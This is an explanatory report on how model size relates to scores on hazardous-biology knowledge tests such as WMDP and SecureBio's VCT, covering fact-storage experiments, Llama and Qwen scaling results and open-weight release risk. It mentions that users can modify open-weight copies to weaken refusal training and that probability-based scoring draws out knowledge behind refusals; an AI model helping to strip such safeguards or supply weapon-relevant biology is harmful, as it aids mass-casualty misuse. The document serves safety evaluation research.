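# Model size and hazardous biological knowledge: what knowledge tests show, and what they imply for weapons risk and open-weight release

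## What is being asked and how hazardous knowledge is tested

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Those collections include a great deal of biology and chemistry, so the models can answer questions in both subjects. Some answers involve hazardous knowledge, meaning facts and know-how that would help someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) described governments and major AI companies building tests for such knowledge, amid wider concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most testing since then has dealt with biology.

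Larger models tend to score higher on these tests. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and estimated that the dangerous capability that a model's refusals hold back grows with the model's size. This pattern concerns answers to test questions, and several further claims have to hold before we can infer much about weapons from it. If larger models do bring people closer to weapons, that bears directly on whether developers should publish their most capable models for anyone to download.

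### Four steps from model size to harm

The inference has four parts, and each could fail while the others held:

1. A larger model stores more hazardous knowledge.
2. A model that stores more hazardous knowledge scores higher on the tests.
3. A model that scores higher gives a person more useful help with dangerous work.
4. More useful help leads to more harm, or makes harm more likely.

The training text determines what a model stores, within a limit set by the model's size. A very large model trained on text with no virology in it would have no virology to recall. Developers also tend to train their larger models with more computing power, and sometimes on more or better text, so comparing a small model with a large one seldom isolates the effect of size.

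A test score can overstate or understate a model's stored knowledge. A model can pick the right option by luck or from a clue in the wording, and it can also hold the answer but refuse to give it. Li and colleagues count whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Dombrowski and colleagues use the same method, explaining that it yields an answer even where the model's written reply would have been a refusal. A score of this kind is therefore evidence of latent capability, which is what a model could do with its knowledge if it did not refuse and if someone drew that knowledge out fully. It does not measure how the model behaves when a member of the public asks it for help.

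Dombrowski and colleagues try to account for behaviour as well as knowledge. They multiply a model's accuracy on a knowledge test by the share of openly harmful requests it complies with, and call the product its effective dangerous capability. A model with 80% accuracy that complied with one harmful request in ten would score 0.08. They present this as a limited estimate. A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous requests paired with expert answers. They know of no such collection, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. Using this product also assumes that accuracy on multiple-choice questions can stand in for the accuracy of open-ended advice. The third step concerns whether one predicts the other.

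Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. On this reading, a low score is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Donoughe raises a different difficulty in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a post he wrote on stepping down as head of the AI group at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. He argues that measuring the model alone can mislead because scientific work increasingly comes from a person and a model correcting each other. The help a person gets depends on what they ask, what they notice and whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

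A biological attack requires materials, equipment, practical skill and intent as well as knowledge. Critics of knowledge tests often say that these other requirements are the real bottlenecks. Li and colleagues give three replies. First, laboratory automation, outsourcing and the spread of amateur biology may loosen the physical constraints, so those constraints cannot be relied on to last. Second, some knowledge directly helps a person get around them. Third, knowledge of a more dangerous agent raises the expected damage even if most attempts fail for other reasons. These replies show that knowledge is worth measuring, but they do not establish how often knowledge leads to harm, and a test score cannot establish this either.

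### Size, open weights and risk

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns during training. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so two models of the same size can differ widely in training compute.

Model size has become ambiguous because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each word, so its active size is smaller than its total size. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters in total and 23.4 billion active, a little under 5%. Beam has more total parameters than the largest Llama 3 model, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every word, but fewer active parameters than the 70-billion version. Anyone who claims that larger models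 know more therefore has to specify which size they mean.

Beam is also an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the parameters. Anyone can run or alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, into four groups. Developers can limit what the model knows, train it to refuse, monitor and block its inputs and outputs, and control who has access. They can limit its knowledge through data filtering (removing selected material before training) or unlearning (altering a trained model so that it loses selected knowledge). A company that runs a model on its own servers can use all four types of safeguard together. Once it publishes the weights, monitoring and access control no longer apply to anyone who runs a copy, and users can modify their copy in ways that weaken its training to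 refuse. The latent capability of an open-weight model is therefore much closer to what a determined user can get from it.

Uplift is how much better a person performs with a model than the same person could with other resources, such as a search engine or a library. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. A model might help an untrained person much more than a search engine would, yet its release might add almost no marginal risk because an equally helpful model is already free to download.

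Reflection AI ran a small trial in which ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Because no group worked without a model, the trial can compare Beam with Kimi K3 but cannot show how much either improves on a person's other resources. That suits Reflection AI's stated approach, which is to ask whether a release adds risk to what is already available. Finding out whether open-weight models as a class have raised the danger would require a different comparison.

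### How experts built WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is the easiest public test to run on a new model, because the questions are free to download and a program can mark them. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (*The WMDP Benchmark*, a web announcement by the Center for AI Safety, which convened the project, gives 4,157; the smaller figure comes from a later version of the paper.) None of them covers radiological or nuclear weapons. Because more than half of the questions concern computer attacks, an average over the whole test is a poor guide to biological knowledge, and researchers interested in biology use only the biology questions.

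Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers began with threat models, which describe the stages of an attack and where a language model might help. In biology, the stages run from planning, through a repeated cycle of designing, building and testing, to release. In cybersecurity, they run from reconnaissance to what an intruder does after breaking in, and in chemistry, from obtaining materials to using the weapon.

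The biology questions cover the threat model unevenly by design. They concentrate on agents that spread from person to person, where the authors expect advances in biotechnology to add most to the danger, and give less room to lethal agents that do not spread. They cover the release of an agent only through the questions on past weapons and attacks. The six biology categories are virology with both peaceful and harmful uses, the history of biological weapons and terrorism, methods of reconstructing and editing viruses, research on making pathogens more dangerous, viral vectors (the modified viruses that carry genes in some therapies), and ways access to pathogens might widen.

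WMDP was also built as a target for unlearning research, which shaped its content. A researcher removes knowledge from a model, then uses WMDP to check that the knowledge is gone and other tests to check that general ability remains. WMDP therefore mostly leaves out defensive knowledge such as laboratory safety, since removing it would make a model less useful to legitimate users. As a result, the test focuses more on offensive knowledge than a neutral survey of the field would.

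### Why the questions are proxies

Asking a model about the most dangerous facts would be the most direct way to test whether it knows them, but the test would also give attackers a compact guide. Li and colleagues therefore divided knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general textbook science, which they want models to keep. The highest is material that would directly assist an attack, which they wanted to keep out of the test. WMDP draws its questions from the middle level. These proxy questions cover material that is close to hazardous knowledge but judged safe to publish, and they are used to estimate a model's hazardous knowledge.

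A question can be close to the dangerous material in several ways. It may cover a precursor, which a person would need to learn first, a neighbour, which is a safe topic in the same area, or a component, which is one of several pieces of knowledge that an attack would require. In each case the reasoning is statistical. The more of the surrounding literature a model has absorbed, the more of the dangerous part it has probably absorbed too.

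To keep the most hazardous knowledge out of the test, subject experts flagged any question they thought sensitive, and every flagged question was dropped immediately. Because most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, two more experts checked each question in those subjects. Lawyers then helped assess the whole set against United States export-control rules.

During this screening, the researchers withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They used these to check whether the public questions are a good proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on both sets before and after applying their unlearning method. Both times, its accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones, and they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy. The result is encouraging, but it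 comes from one small model in two states. It doesn't show whether the public and private scores stay close as models grow, which matters most for a claim about size.

### Later tests of practical judgement

Much laboratory skill lies in working out why an experiment has failed, and a person can know many facts about viruses without being able to do this. Scientists use the term "tacit knowledge" for the part of this skill that rarely appears in print. The WMDP paper says that its biology questions include some tacit knowledge. SecureBio set out to test for it directly with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which it calls its flagship tacit-knowledge benchmark.

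In VCT, the model receives a description of a situation in a virology laboratory, with the information needed to work on it, and has to decide which factors are relevant and what to change. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) explains that each SecureBio test is meant to measure one specific capability. SecureBio can then combine several tests to cover one route to an attack, and recombine them if the route of most concern changes. Cai also notes that VCT is limited to single exchanges. A real user can ask again, report what went wrong and get a better answer.

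Three other SecureBio tests cover related topics. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory knowledge and provides a baseline for the more specialised tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their possible use in weapons. World-Class Biology (WCB) contains hard research problems that may require unpublished insights to solve. Ben Mueller of SecureBio, in the same post as Donoughe, says it is meant to detect when a model can stand in for a scientist with rare, specialised expertise. The table compares the four SecureBio tests with the biology part of WMDP. It uses the versions that Reflection AI ran, which were the August 2025 release of MBCT and 2026 releases of the other three.

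| Test | Subject | Questions | How a model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | Knowledge close to biological weapons | 1,273 | Picks one option of four |
| MBCT | Molecular biology, biochemistry and cell biology | 200 | Selects every correct statement |
| VCT | Practical virology and troubleshooting | 279, of which 107 need no images | Selects every correct statement |
| HPCT | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 100 | Selects every correct statement |
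| WCB | Advanced research problems | 96, in 46 scenarios | Writes a free answer |

VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it too is a proxy, for skill as well as for facts. Reflection AI, which used only the 107 questions without images, says that performance on them does not establish that a model is willing to help, that an experiment would succeed, or that a user would do better with the model's assistance. A developer publishing a model's weights has reason to stress these limits, but they are real, and they apply to low scores as well as high ones.

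How far a written test can capture tacit knowledge is disputed. Sceptics hold that much of an expert's skill is manual or rests on intuitions that nobody can write down. Donoughe reports that, in SecureBio's experience, scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words, and that tacit knowledge matters less than many of them think. His post gives no data for this, and his former group's tests depend on its being at least partly true. SecureBio has also moved towards tests of action. Its *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces ABC-Bench, in which a model uses software tools to work on discrete technical tasks instead of answering questions. This is closer to testing whether a model can give useful help, although the model still works alone.

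### How scoring changes what a number means

On a four-choice test a model that picks at random gets about 25% right, so a score of 40% reflects much less knowledge than it may seem to. Chance-corrected accuracy removes the effect of guessing:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing then scores 0 and answering every question correctly scores 1. The formula assumes that a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance, and solving for *k* gives the formula.

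Correcting for guessing makes the measured effect of unlearning on Zephyr-7B larger. Li and colleagues report that the model scored 63.7% on the biology questions before unlearning, which corrects to (0.637 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.52. After unlearning it scored 31.2%, which corrects to about 0.08. Raw accuracy fell by roughly half, but the corrected score fell by about five-sixths. The correction never changes the order of models on a single test, but it does change the ratios between their scores, which matters when estimating how many times more a large model knows than a small one that scores near 25%.

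Models often have partial knowledge, which the formula does not account for. If a model could rule out two wrong options on every question and guessed between the other two, it would score 50%. The formula would count a third of the answers as known, although the model could not narrow any question to one option.

VCT, MBCT and HPCT use exact-match scoring, which makes guessing much less likely to succeed. Each VCT and MBCT question comes with four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no wrong one. A model that decided on each statement at random would answer correctly once in 16 attempts with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten. Raw scores on these tests therefore look low beside WMDP scores, even for human experts, who averaged 21.1% on the VCT questions without images.

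The scoring methods also treat refusals differently. Reflection AI's exact-match runs count a refusal as a wrong answer, whereas reading the probabilities of the four letters gives an answer even when the model would refuse. A model that often refuses can therefore get a VCT score that understates its knowledge. WCB has no options to guess from, and Reflection AI had three language models grade the answers against an expert-written rubric and decide by majority vote. Versions of all three were also among the 13 models tested.

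Exact-match scoring can also make a steady, moderate improvement in judging single statements appear as a steep rise in test scores as models get larger. Suppose each question has eight statements and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right only 17% of the time. If a larger model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, it gets 43% of questions right.

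## How much factual knowledge a model of a given size can store

A language model that answers without a search tool can draw only on its parameters. Each parameter is a number of limited precision, so a model with more parameters has room for more facts. This is the basic reason to expect larger models to store more hazardous knowledge. It does not establish how much a parameter can hold, or whether capacity is what limits a model's knowledge in practice.

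### Counting bits per parameter

Nobody can say how many facts an ordinary collection of text contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented facts. A program named many imaginary people, picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer at random from fixed lists, and wrote the results up as short English biographies. Because the picks were random, a model could not work out one attribute from another and had to memorise each one.

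Drawing the attributes at random also makes it possible to count the information in them. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so naming one university out of 300 takes log₂(300), or about 8.2 bits. One person's attributes come to 47.6 bits, excluding the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters on sets of 10,000 to 10 million people. They used the probability each model gave to the correct answers to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters.

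The best models stored a little over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The figure stayed close to 2 when the researchers made the networks deeper or wider, lengthened the attributes, or had another language model rewrite the biographies in more varied prose. After training on practice questions about half of the people, the models could answer questions about the other half, so they had stored facts they could use and had not merely memorised sentences.

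Morris and colleagues later made a higher estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) note that this estimate comes from random sequences, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies. In their own experiments, they looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. They found that the number of facts grew exponentially with the model's width, whereas earlier experiments had found only proportional growth with the number of parameters. Width is a poor measure of these models' size, though, because every entity had its own entry in the model's vocabulary, and in the largest experiment the vocabulary table took up 99% of the parameters. When they counted all the parameters, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets. The largest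 of these had only 49,920 facts, but the result is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's, which came from a quite different experiment.

### Why total room is probably not the limit

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3, could hold about 101 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the figures would be about 3.2 and 182 gigabytes. These figures are all extrapolations, since Allen-Zhu and Li's largest model had half a billion parameters. Their models also learned only biographies, whereas a real model needs some of its parameters for grammar, arithmetic and code.

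Even so, the totals are large compared with what people have written down. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and the non-overlapping content of English textbooks total about 20.5 billion words and contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would just fit in the 7-billion-parameter model. A specialist literature is much smaller. At the same ratio of bits to words, a field with 100,000 papers of 5,000 words each would contain about 0.34 billion bits (43 megabytes), or 2.4% of that model's capacity. If the papers were ten times as dense in facts as Wikipedia and textbooks, they would still fill only about a quarter of it.

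If storage capacity were the only constraint, a 7-billion-parameter model could store as much knowledge of a specialist field as one with 405 billion parameters. Any advantage the larger model has on such material must therefore come mainly from how training fills that capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact 1,000 times. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Every statement of a fact counts as an exposure, so a model might see the capital of France stated many thousands of times in a single pass through the web. But it might see a detail from one virology paper only in that paper, a review article and a handful of papers that cite it.

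*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a similar dependence on repetition with real facts, taken from company records and from Wikidata, a public database. The number of facts that a model could memorise rose in proportion to its size, and kept rising with further training until about 1,000 passes through the data. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models memorised almost nothing accurately, though that threshold is specific to this experiment, which required at least 95% accuracy across the whole set of facts. Models also memorise frequent facts more readily, and facts learned later can overwrite earlier ones. Both effects make a model less likely to retain rare facts.

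Other text in the training data can also reduce how many useful facts a model stores. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. The model still saw every useful fact 100 times, but its capacity for those facts fell by up to a factor of 20. Capacity did not fall when the added text instead repeated facts about the same 1,000 people. Showing the model the useful facts more often reduced the loss. Adding a marker, similar to a trusted website's name, to the start of each useful passage limited the loss to a factor of two.

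In the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model would have 0.05 bits per parameter for facts seen about 100 times. That is 44 megabytes, roughly the size of the imagined literature, and it would also have to hold facts about every other subject that appears as rarely in the training text. A 405-billion-parameter model would have about 2.5 gigabytes. This calculation extrapolates far from a single worst-case result, but it shows how model size can matter for a small body of knowledge even when both models have ample total capacity.

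These findings also mean that a model's parameter count does not firmly limit its specialist knowledge. Lu and colleagues suggest repeating facts that rarely appear in the training data so that models retain them. A developer who repeated one field's literature often enough could plausibly teach it to a small model.

### Why accuracy rises with the logarithm of size

Researchers who test recall of rare facts often find that each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites Kandpal and colleagues, who found that a straight-line fit of accuracy against the logarithm of parameter count explained 98% of the variation within the BLOOM family of models. (This is Bojie Li of Pine AI, not the Li of the WMDP paper or Allen-Zhu's co-author.)

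Rank all facts by how often the training text states them. Under a simple power law, known as Zipf's law, the fact at rank *r* appears in proportion to 1/*r*, so the hundredth fact appears a hundredth as often as the first. Assume that a model learns the most frequent facts first and stops at some rank *R*. Assume also that *R* is proportional to the number of parameters *N*, as the storage experiments suggest:

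*R* = *cN*

Now suppose that a test has the same number of questions from each tenfold band of ranks: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on up to the rarest fact tested, at rank *M*. The model answers every question up to rank *R* and none beyond it. Its accuracy is the share of the bands that it covers:

accuracy = log *R* / log *M* = (log *N* + log *c*) / log *M*

Multiplying *N* by ten adds 1 to log₁₀ *N*, which raises accuracy by 1 / log₁₀ *M*, whatever the model's starting size. If *M* is a billion, each tenfold increase in *N* raises accuracy by one-ninth, or about 11 percentage points. If competition from other text makes *R* grow more slowly than *N*, for example as its square root, accuracy still rises in a straight line with log₁₀ *N*, but less steeply.

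Whether accuracy grows with the logarithm of model size depends on how the test-writer chooses the questions. If the questions came evenly from all the facts, most would concern very rare ones, accuracy would be *R*/*M*, and a model ten times larger would answer ten times as many. Accuracy grows logarithmically if questions appear in proportion to how often people mention each fact, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*R* grows roughly as the logarithm of *R*. Li attributes the pattern to the number of facts above a frequency cutoff, which he says grows logarithmically. Under a power law, however, that number grows as a power of the cutoff, so the logarithm has to come from the mix of questions. The pattern should therefore appear on tests that range from familiar facts to obscure ones, but it may not appear on tests confined to one level of difficulty.

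### Testing obscure facts across 93 models

Li's test began with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and he kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. The harder questions are mostly about details such as the year an institution was founded, or a little-known computer scientist's speciality and one piece of their work. Li chose facts that a model cannot work out from other knowledge, so he calls them incompressible.

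Li then compared accuracy with size for 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points to accuracy. A straight line against the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R-squared 0.910). The fit gives only a rough estimate of an individual model's size from its score, with a 90% range from about a third of the estimate to about three times it.

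Li's method of building the tiers explains part of the slope. He used a series of landmark models of increasing size and placed each question in the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly. The five open-weight landmarks run from 0.5 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, and by construction each one answers one more tier than the one below it. Their scores therefore rise by four steps of one-seventh over 3.3 tenfold increases in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the measured 15.9. The real evidence that size governs recall of obscure facts is that the other 88 models, built by many different developers, fall near the same line, which the design did not guarantee.

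Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total size accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active size for 41%. The storage experiments also suggest that total size matters more. Allen-Zhu and Li built a model that used only 8.8% of its parameters for each word and found that its capacity, measured against total parameters, fell by a factor of just 1.3. So for stored facts, Beam should behave more like a 501-billion-parameter model than a 23-billion-parameter one. On Li's line, accuracy differs by about 21 percentage points between those two sizes.

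Li also asked whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is not statistically distinguishable from no change.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is a preprint by one author at a company, and its first version had serious faults. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), two critics who sign themselves Benjamin and Lawrence reran that version's analysis of 89 models. They found that the code set negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not, and they flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. The R-squared ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 depending on choices like these. Their corrections also cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5, a closed model, from 9.7 trillion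 parameters to about 1.5 trillion, though they consider neither estimate reliable. In a reply to their post, Li, the preprint's author, wrote that his AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, that nobody had reviewed the work, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The revised version no longer deducts points for wrong answers, which removes the scoring problem. It also gives ranges for closed models and drops 89 flawed questions, fewer than the critics had flagged. Li again had a coding agent run the experiments and write the paper, so independent replication matters more than usual. The result about time has had some replication. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis on the first version's data while allowing for differences between developers and between model families, leaving out the landmark models, and scoring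 with and without the deduction. None of these changes produced a gain anywhere near the one Li was testing for.

### The densing law and what it leaves out

Li tested a prediction drawn from the "densing law", which holds that models' ability per parameter increases over time. As Benjamin and Lawrence explain, its proponents define a model's density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At the 3.5-month doubling time Li uses, a new model would match one ten times its size from about a year earlier, and scores on Li's probes would have risen by about 1.3 points a month at a fixed size, ten times the measured rate.

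Li also estimated the monthly gain at a fixed size on four established tests, using scores that developers had published.

| Test | What it mainly requires | Open-weight models | Gain per month at fixed size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Reasoning about graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning, in harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning, in exam questions | 30 | 0.58 |
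| SimpleQA | Recall of short facts | 10 | 0.03 |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | Recall of obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |

The tests that depend most on reasoning improved fastest, and the two tests of recall hardly improved. Li's explanation is that better training can teach a general method with fewer parameters, whereas an arbitrary fact takes up the same number of bits however good the training is. The rapid gains may also have other causes, since developers choose which scores to publish and questions from well-known tests end up in training text. The rate is also uncertain. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion one from 2023. That is a tenfold gain in about three years, but doubling every 3.5 months would produce it in less than one. Benjamin and Lawrence call the original densing-law paper "very suspect" but give no reasons. They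 also point out that the law never covered recall of facts, so Li's result limits its scope and does not refute it.

None of these experiments tested biology, so applying their results to it is an inference. For textbook biology, both accounts imply that small models will do well. The main facts appear so often in the training text that even a modest model retains them, and under the densing law, any reasoning the questions require will need fewer parameters each year. Once small models answer nearly everything, larger ones can score only slightly higher. On Li's easiest tier, a tenfold increase in size added only 7 points.

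Recall of obscure facts should depend on a model's total size and improve little with release date. Size should matter most for facts of intermediate obscurity. In Li's fourth tier, whose questions the 32-billion-parameter landmark model missed and the 235-billion one answered, a tenfold increase in size raised scores by about 30 points. In the hardest tier it raised them by 2, because even the largest open-weight models answered very few questions correctly. A famous subject can still have obscure details. For the most prominent entities in Li's test, models got names right 73% of the time and founding years 47%. A widely discussed virus may likewise have properties that only a few papers report, and a model's fluency about the virus would be a poor guide to whether it has retained them. WMDP's biology questions mix familiar and specialist material, so size may not affect them all equally.

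Troubleshooting a failed experiment requires both reasoning from symptoms to causes and knowing which reagents, cell lines or conditions tend to cause trouble. If the densing law holds for reasoning, small models should improve quickly at that part while still lacking the less common details. More reasoning would not supply those details. When Li let models think at length before answering, their scores on his probes rose by only 2.3 points on average, with no gain on the most obscure tier.

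A search tool could supply many of those details. Lu and colleagues conclude that storing facts in parameters is so inefficient that developers should let models look them up. A small model that reasons well and can search the specialist literature might troubleshoot almost as well as a much larger one without search. Its parameter count and closed-book test score would then understate the help it could give.

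## Test accuracy by size within one model family

Giving one biology test to several sizes of the same model family is a more direct check than the storage experiments. A developer usually builds every size with the same basic design and similar training text and methods, and changes mainly the number of parameters. If the larger models score higher, better text or training methods are a less likely explanation than they would be for models from different companies.

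Even an ideal comparison within a family cannot separate the effect of model size from that of training compute, because a model ten times larger takes about ten times the compute to train on the same text. The comparison shows what developers get when they scale up in the usual way, but not whether a small model could match a larger one if trained for much longer.

### Results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

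Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI ran all three parts of WMDP on Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They used the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy for the models as released, counting the most probable answer letter as the model's answer.

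| Model | Parameters (billions) | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 57% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 66% | 46% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 73% | 53% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 83% | 67% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 82% | 65% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 | 85% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 75% | 50% | 53% |
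| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 81% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 | 84% | 64% | 63% |

Scores rose with every step up in size, in both families and all three subjects. Chance in the choice of questions cannot explain rises this large. With 1,273 biology questions, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points at a score of 85% and just under 3 points at 57%. The chemistry part has only 408 questions, so its margins are between 4 and 5 points, but the scores of the 1-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter Llama models differ by 33 points.

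Since the sizes span a factor of several hundred, it is convenient to express the rise as points gained per tenfold increase in size:

slope = (accuracy of largest − accuracy of smallest) / log₁₀(size of largest / size of smallest)

Dombrowski and colleagues' summary says that Llama biology scores rise from around 55% to approximately 85%. Over a 405-fold increase in model size, that is about 11.5 points per tenfold increase (30 / log₁₀(405)). Replacing the 55% with the 57% in their detailed results gives 10.7 points, and a straight line fitted to the five sizes gives 10.6. Doubling the size of a Llama model therefore added about 3 points on average.

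Correcting for guessing makes the gain look larger. An accuracy of 55% corrects to 0.40 and 85% to 0.80, so on the rounded figures the largest model appears to answer twice as many questions without guessing as the smallest. If the smallest model's accuracy is taken as 57%, the corrected score rises from 0.43 to 0.80. The corrected score rose from 0.20 to 0.64 in chemistry and from 0.15 to 0.49 in cybersecurity. Both more than tripled, although their raw slopes of 12.7 and 10.0 points are similar to biology's, because the small Llama models were only a little above guessing in these subjects but already well above it in biology.

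Qwen's biology score rose by 15.3 points per tenfold increase in size, a steeper slope than Llama's. But almost half of that rise came between the two smallest models, and the smallest model's score is not very stable. Dombrowski and colleagues retested their models after brief extra training on small sets of conversations. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had scored 51%, scored 55% after training on one set of 1,000 conversations and 45% after training on a different set of 51. Neither set could have taught or erased much biology, so the swing probably reflects how reliably such a small model handles the multiple-choice format. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model scored 85% in every version. Without the smallest Qwen model, Qwen's slope falls to 10.1 points, close to Llama's.

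### Why a straight line has to bend

A slope of 10.7 points cannot hold at every size, because accuracy cannot fall below the guessing rate of 25% or rise above 100%. If extended, the Llama line would reach 25% at about 1 million parameters and 100% at about 10 trillion, so it has to level off before reaching either limit.

Li describes accuracy on each tier of his obscure-fact test with an S-shaped curve. In a simplified version of it, the chance-corrected accuracy *s* depends on *x*, the logarithm of the model's size:

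*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the point at which a model knows half the material, and *k* sets how quickly knowledge rises around that point. The curve's slope is *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*). It peaks when *s* is 0.5, then falls to about two-thirds of that peak at 0.8 and under a fifth at 0.95. A large model gains less from further growth partly because little of the material is left to learn.

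The score on a test that mixes easy and hard questions is the sum of many such curves with different midpoints. This sum rises in a nearly straight line as long as larger models keep learning to answer harder questions, as on Li's test. It flattens once models have learned to answer most of the questions they can.

The Llama biology scores rose more slowly as the models grew. The gain per tenfold increase in parameters was about 19 points between 1 and 3 billion parameters, 16 between 3 and 8 billion, 11 between 8 and 70 billion, and only 3 between 70 and 405 billion (using the Llama 3.1 model at 70 billion). A single S-shaped curve would produce a smaller drop, with the last gain about two-thirds of the first. Sampling error is too small to explain this discrepancy. The 70 and 405 billion parameter models scored 83% and 85%, and the difference between them has a margin of error of about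 3 points if we treat the two scores as independent. Even at the top of that range, the last gain would be under 7 points per tenfold increase.

The remaining biology questions may concern facts too rare for even a 405-billion-parameter model to have retained. Some may have ambiguous or wrong answer keys, which would put the highest practical score below 100%. In either case, WMDP biology has become a poor test for comparing very large models. From 70 to 405 billion parameters, the chemistry and cybersecurity scores each rose by 6 points, so the larger model did have more knowledge in those subjects, where scores still had room to rise. Two frontier models with nearly equal biology scores may still differ considerably in knowledge.

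### What else differs between the sizes

"Llama 3" covers three releases. The 1-billion and 3-billion models come from Llama 3.2, the 8-billion and 405-billion models from Llama 3.1, and the 70-billion model in the main comparison from Llama 3.3. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested the 70-billion Llama 3.1 model, which shows roughly how much scores can differ between releases at the same size. The two 70-billion models differ by no more than 2 points on any part of WMDP, but by more on general tests. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 scored 71.2% on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, against 68.0% for Llama 3.1, and 50.0% against 45.0% on the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond. The report does not explain these gaps, but it describes Llama 3.3 as using more advanced post-training, the stage that shapes how a model responds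 after it has learned from its main body of text. Changes at that stage seem to affect reasoning more than WMDP scores.

This comparison cannot reveal differences in the main stage of training, which would matter more for stored knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues do not say how much text Meta used for each size, or whether it trained the two smallest models to imitate larger ones, a technique known as distillation. Distillation would probably raise their scores above those of ordinary models of the same size, making the measured slope too shallow. The slope would be too steep if training them on less text than the others had lowered their scores, as it probably would. Meta could have done both.

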